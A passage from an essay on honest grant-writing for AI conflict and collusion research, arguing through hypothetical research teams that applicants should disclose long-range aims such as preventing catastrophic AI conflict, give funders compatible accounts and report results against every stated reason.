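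Suppose instead that the present benefit were $400,000. That alone would justify the project's cost, but the funding decision might still depend on the long-range reason. If a rival project offered a present benefit of $600,000 for the same money, the agreement team would win only if the official gave some weight to preventing catastrophe. The team's long-range aim would also affect how it handled unexpected results halfway through the grant. So in most cases the team should mention that aim even when the near-term figures look good.

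Research partners and students, as well as officials, need to know both reasons for the work. ALLEA expects partners in a collaboration to agree on the goals of the research at the outset. An online marketplace that gives the detector team its sales data is such a partner. A doctoral student might join the agreement test to make commercial agents more reliable, then find in the second year that the remaining experiments are all about extortion. The student would have had good reason to want to know that before choosing a topic.

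Intemann's test limits the duty. A researcher does not have to explain a belief that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. But if that belief leads the team to study threats before more common failures, the official should know about that order.

### Give different audiences compatible accounts

People can honestly emphasise different benefits to different audiences. Intemann's example is a climate policy that protects the environment, creates jobs and makes a country less dependent on imported energy. A speaker could talk mostly about jobs to residents of a mining town and mostly about forests to conservationists.

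The detector team could likewise open its application to the competition authority with prices and its application to the Cooperative AI Foundation with AI agents that evade oversight. But unless the two grants pay for different people, it could not honestly tell the authority that its researchers will spend 80% of their time on price data and tell the foundation that they will spend 80% on hidden messages.

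The team can check whether its two applications are compatible by imagining each funder reading the one sent to the other. The authority's staff might find the talk of advanced AI strange, which would do no harm. But if reading it would change their minds about what the team is going to build, the two accounts are incompatible. Sending both applications to both funders would be even simpler.

Compatible accounts can differ in how much they reveal. Some results of the threat theory might make extortion easier, and its team could reasonably leave those out of public summaries. The team should still say publicly that it studies extortion. The public should get an accurate account too, since ALLEA asks for honesty towards colleagues, policymakers and "society at large".

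### Report the results against both reasons

*Charity fundraising*, the official guidance for British charity trustees, tells them to "only use the funds you raise for the purposes for which they were raised". The Association of Fundraising Professionals applies this principle quite strictly. In its example, an organisation accepts a gift for clinical research on children's genetics, closes the programme, and spends the money elsewhere in the same children's department without asking the donor. The association considers this unethical, even though the money still helps sick children.

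The agreement team would be doing much the same thing if it won a grant to study failed commercial contracts and spent the money studying threats. Both topics are research on AI bargaining, but the agency agreed to fund only the work on contracts. When the funder is a foundation, the Fundraising Regulator's list of ways to communicate appropriately includes getting the funder's written permission before changing how a grant is spent.

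The regulator also requires anyone who collects money for a specific purpose, such as mending a church roof, to explain what will happen if the appeal raises too much or too little. Research teams could do something similar. The agreement team could say in its proposal that if developers fix the common failures before the grant ends, it will spend the remaining money on studying threats. The official could then object before awarding the grant.

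When the project ends, the team should report how it did on both reasons, including the one where it did worse. Suppose that no developer has changed its agents because of the results, but that failures are just as common in the newest models as in the oldest. The project has produced no present benefit so far, while the case for worrying about future systems has become somewhat stronger. A team that cares mainly about the future will want to call this a success, and its specialist donor may agree. But the agency paid for the project to reduce failed contracts, and the team should tell it that this has not happened.

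At the end of a three-year grant, the team can't tell whether the project prevented a catastrophe. It can report only on its predictions about how present-day findings would carry over to future systems, which is another reason to put those predictions in the proposal. Even a clear result on them would be weak evidence about whether superintelligent systems will ever threaten each other.

### Objections from applicants

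Applicants may say that **proposals are too short** for all this. The disclosure itself doesn't take much room. The agreement team could write:

> We also hope to learn how to prevent catastrophic conflict between far more capable AI systems. We included threats among the tactics we test because of that aim, and we would not propose the project at this size without it.

This statement is 40 words long, about 1.4% of the average proposal in the Danish study of promotional language, which had 2,859 words. The second sentence matters because a bare statement of interest often doesn't help readers much. Intemann makes this point about financial conflicts of interest, where readers learn that something may have biased a study but usually can't tell whether it did. Here, the official can see from the second sentence what the team's aim changed.

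No one lists every motive, and none of the six conditions requires it. A researcher who wants to prevent catastrophe and get promoted only has to mention preventing catastrophe, because only that motive would change what work the official expects.

A harder objection is that **talk of s-risks repels reviewers**. Some will probably reject a good project because it sounds like science fiction, and an honest team may then lose to one that mentioned only prices. Intemann discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Stephen John. John points out that many people wrongly believe good science is free of values, so scientists who are open about their values may lose trust they deserve. When a problem such as climate change is urgent, there may be no time to correct that mistake. Researchers who expect superintelligent AI soon could say the same about their own work.

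Intemann replies that hiding values leaves the false belief in place and gives people a good reason for distrust if they find out. She concedes that there is little evidence on how openness affects trust, so her claim that it works better in the long run is reasonable but not established. The argument from urgency is also weaker for AI conflict research because some specialist donors already accept the long-range reason, and a team in a hurry can apply to them without misleading anyone.

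Plainer wording would remove some of the difficulty. The team can leave out the term "s-risk" and write that it wants to prevent conflicts in which AI systems threaten to cause suffering on an enormous scale. Intemann advises scientists to appeal to widely held values where they can, and most people think extreme suffering is worth preventing. But a team that worries mainly about suffering might, in following this advice, replace one misleading reason with another by writing that it fears human extinction, because reviewers have heard of that.

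Lastly, **a funder who wants only the near-term result may not care about the long-range reason**, and is sometimes right not to. Suppose the competition authority pays the detector team only if its software catches at least 80% of simulated cartels and wrongly flags no more than 5% of honest sellers. The authority can check both numbers itself, so the team's hopes for the distant future make no difference to what the authority gets. But most research grants leave far more to the researchers' judgement, and a funder who has never heard of the long-range reason hasn't decided that it is irrelevant. The team can mention it in a sentence, which the funder is free to ignore.

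### What funders have to do

Applicants are mainly responsible for presenting their reasons honestly, because they know those reasons and choose the evidence. But ALLEA counts funders as part of the research community and expects them to assess proposals in a "transparent and justifiable manner". An agency that gives the most money to whoever promises the largest present benefit is partly to blame when applicants exaggerate that benefit.

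| Condition | What applicants do | What funders do |
|---|---|---|
| True size of the harm | Give the evidence and the main dispute | Check the figure, and don't mark applicants down for admitting a dispute |
| Effect on the harm | Explain who would use the results | Accept "none" as an answer if they also fund long-range work |
| Step to the future | Name the assumptions | Find a reviewer who can judge them |
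| Operative reason | Tell everyone whose decision depends on it | Publish their own reasons for giving and their real criteria |
| Compatible accounts | Write nothing that another funder's copy would contradict | Never ask a grantee to tell the public a different story |
| Reporting | Report on both reasons | Ask for both, and accept honest reports of failure |

The duty to publish real criteria matters most when money passes through several organisations. The Cooperative AI Foundation already states its long-term criterion in its call on collusion. It could add a link to Macroscopic's statement of its aims, to inform university researchers who would not want money from a donor concerned with s-risks.

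Funders can also make disclosure less risky. An agency could put two boxes on its form, one for present benefits and one for any other aim that shaped the project, and tell reviewers how to score each. If its legal remit covers only present benefits, it should say that the second box won't affect the score. The agreement team could then report its $160,000 benefit in the first box and its fear of catastrophe in the second. It might well lose the grant because the present benefit is too small, but it would know why and could take the project to a donor who values the other aim.
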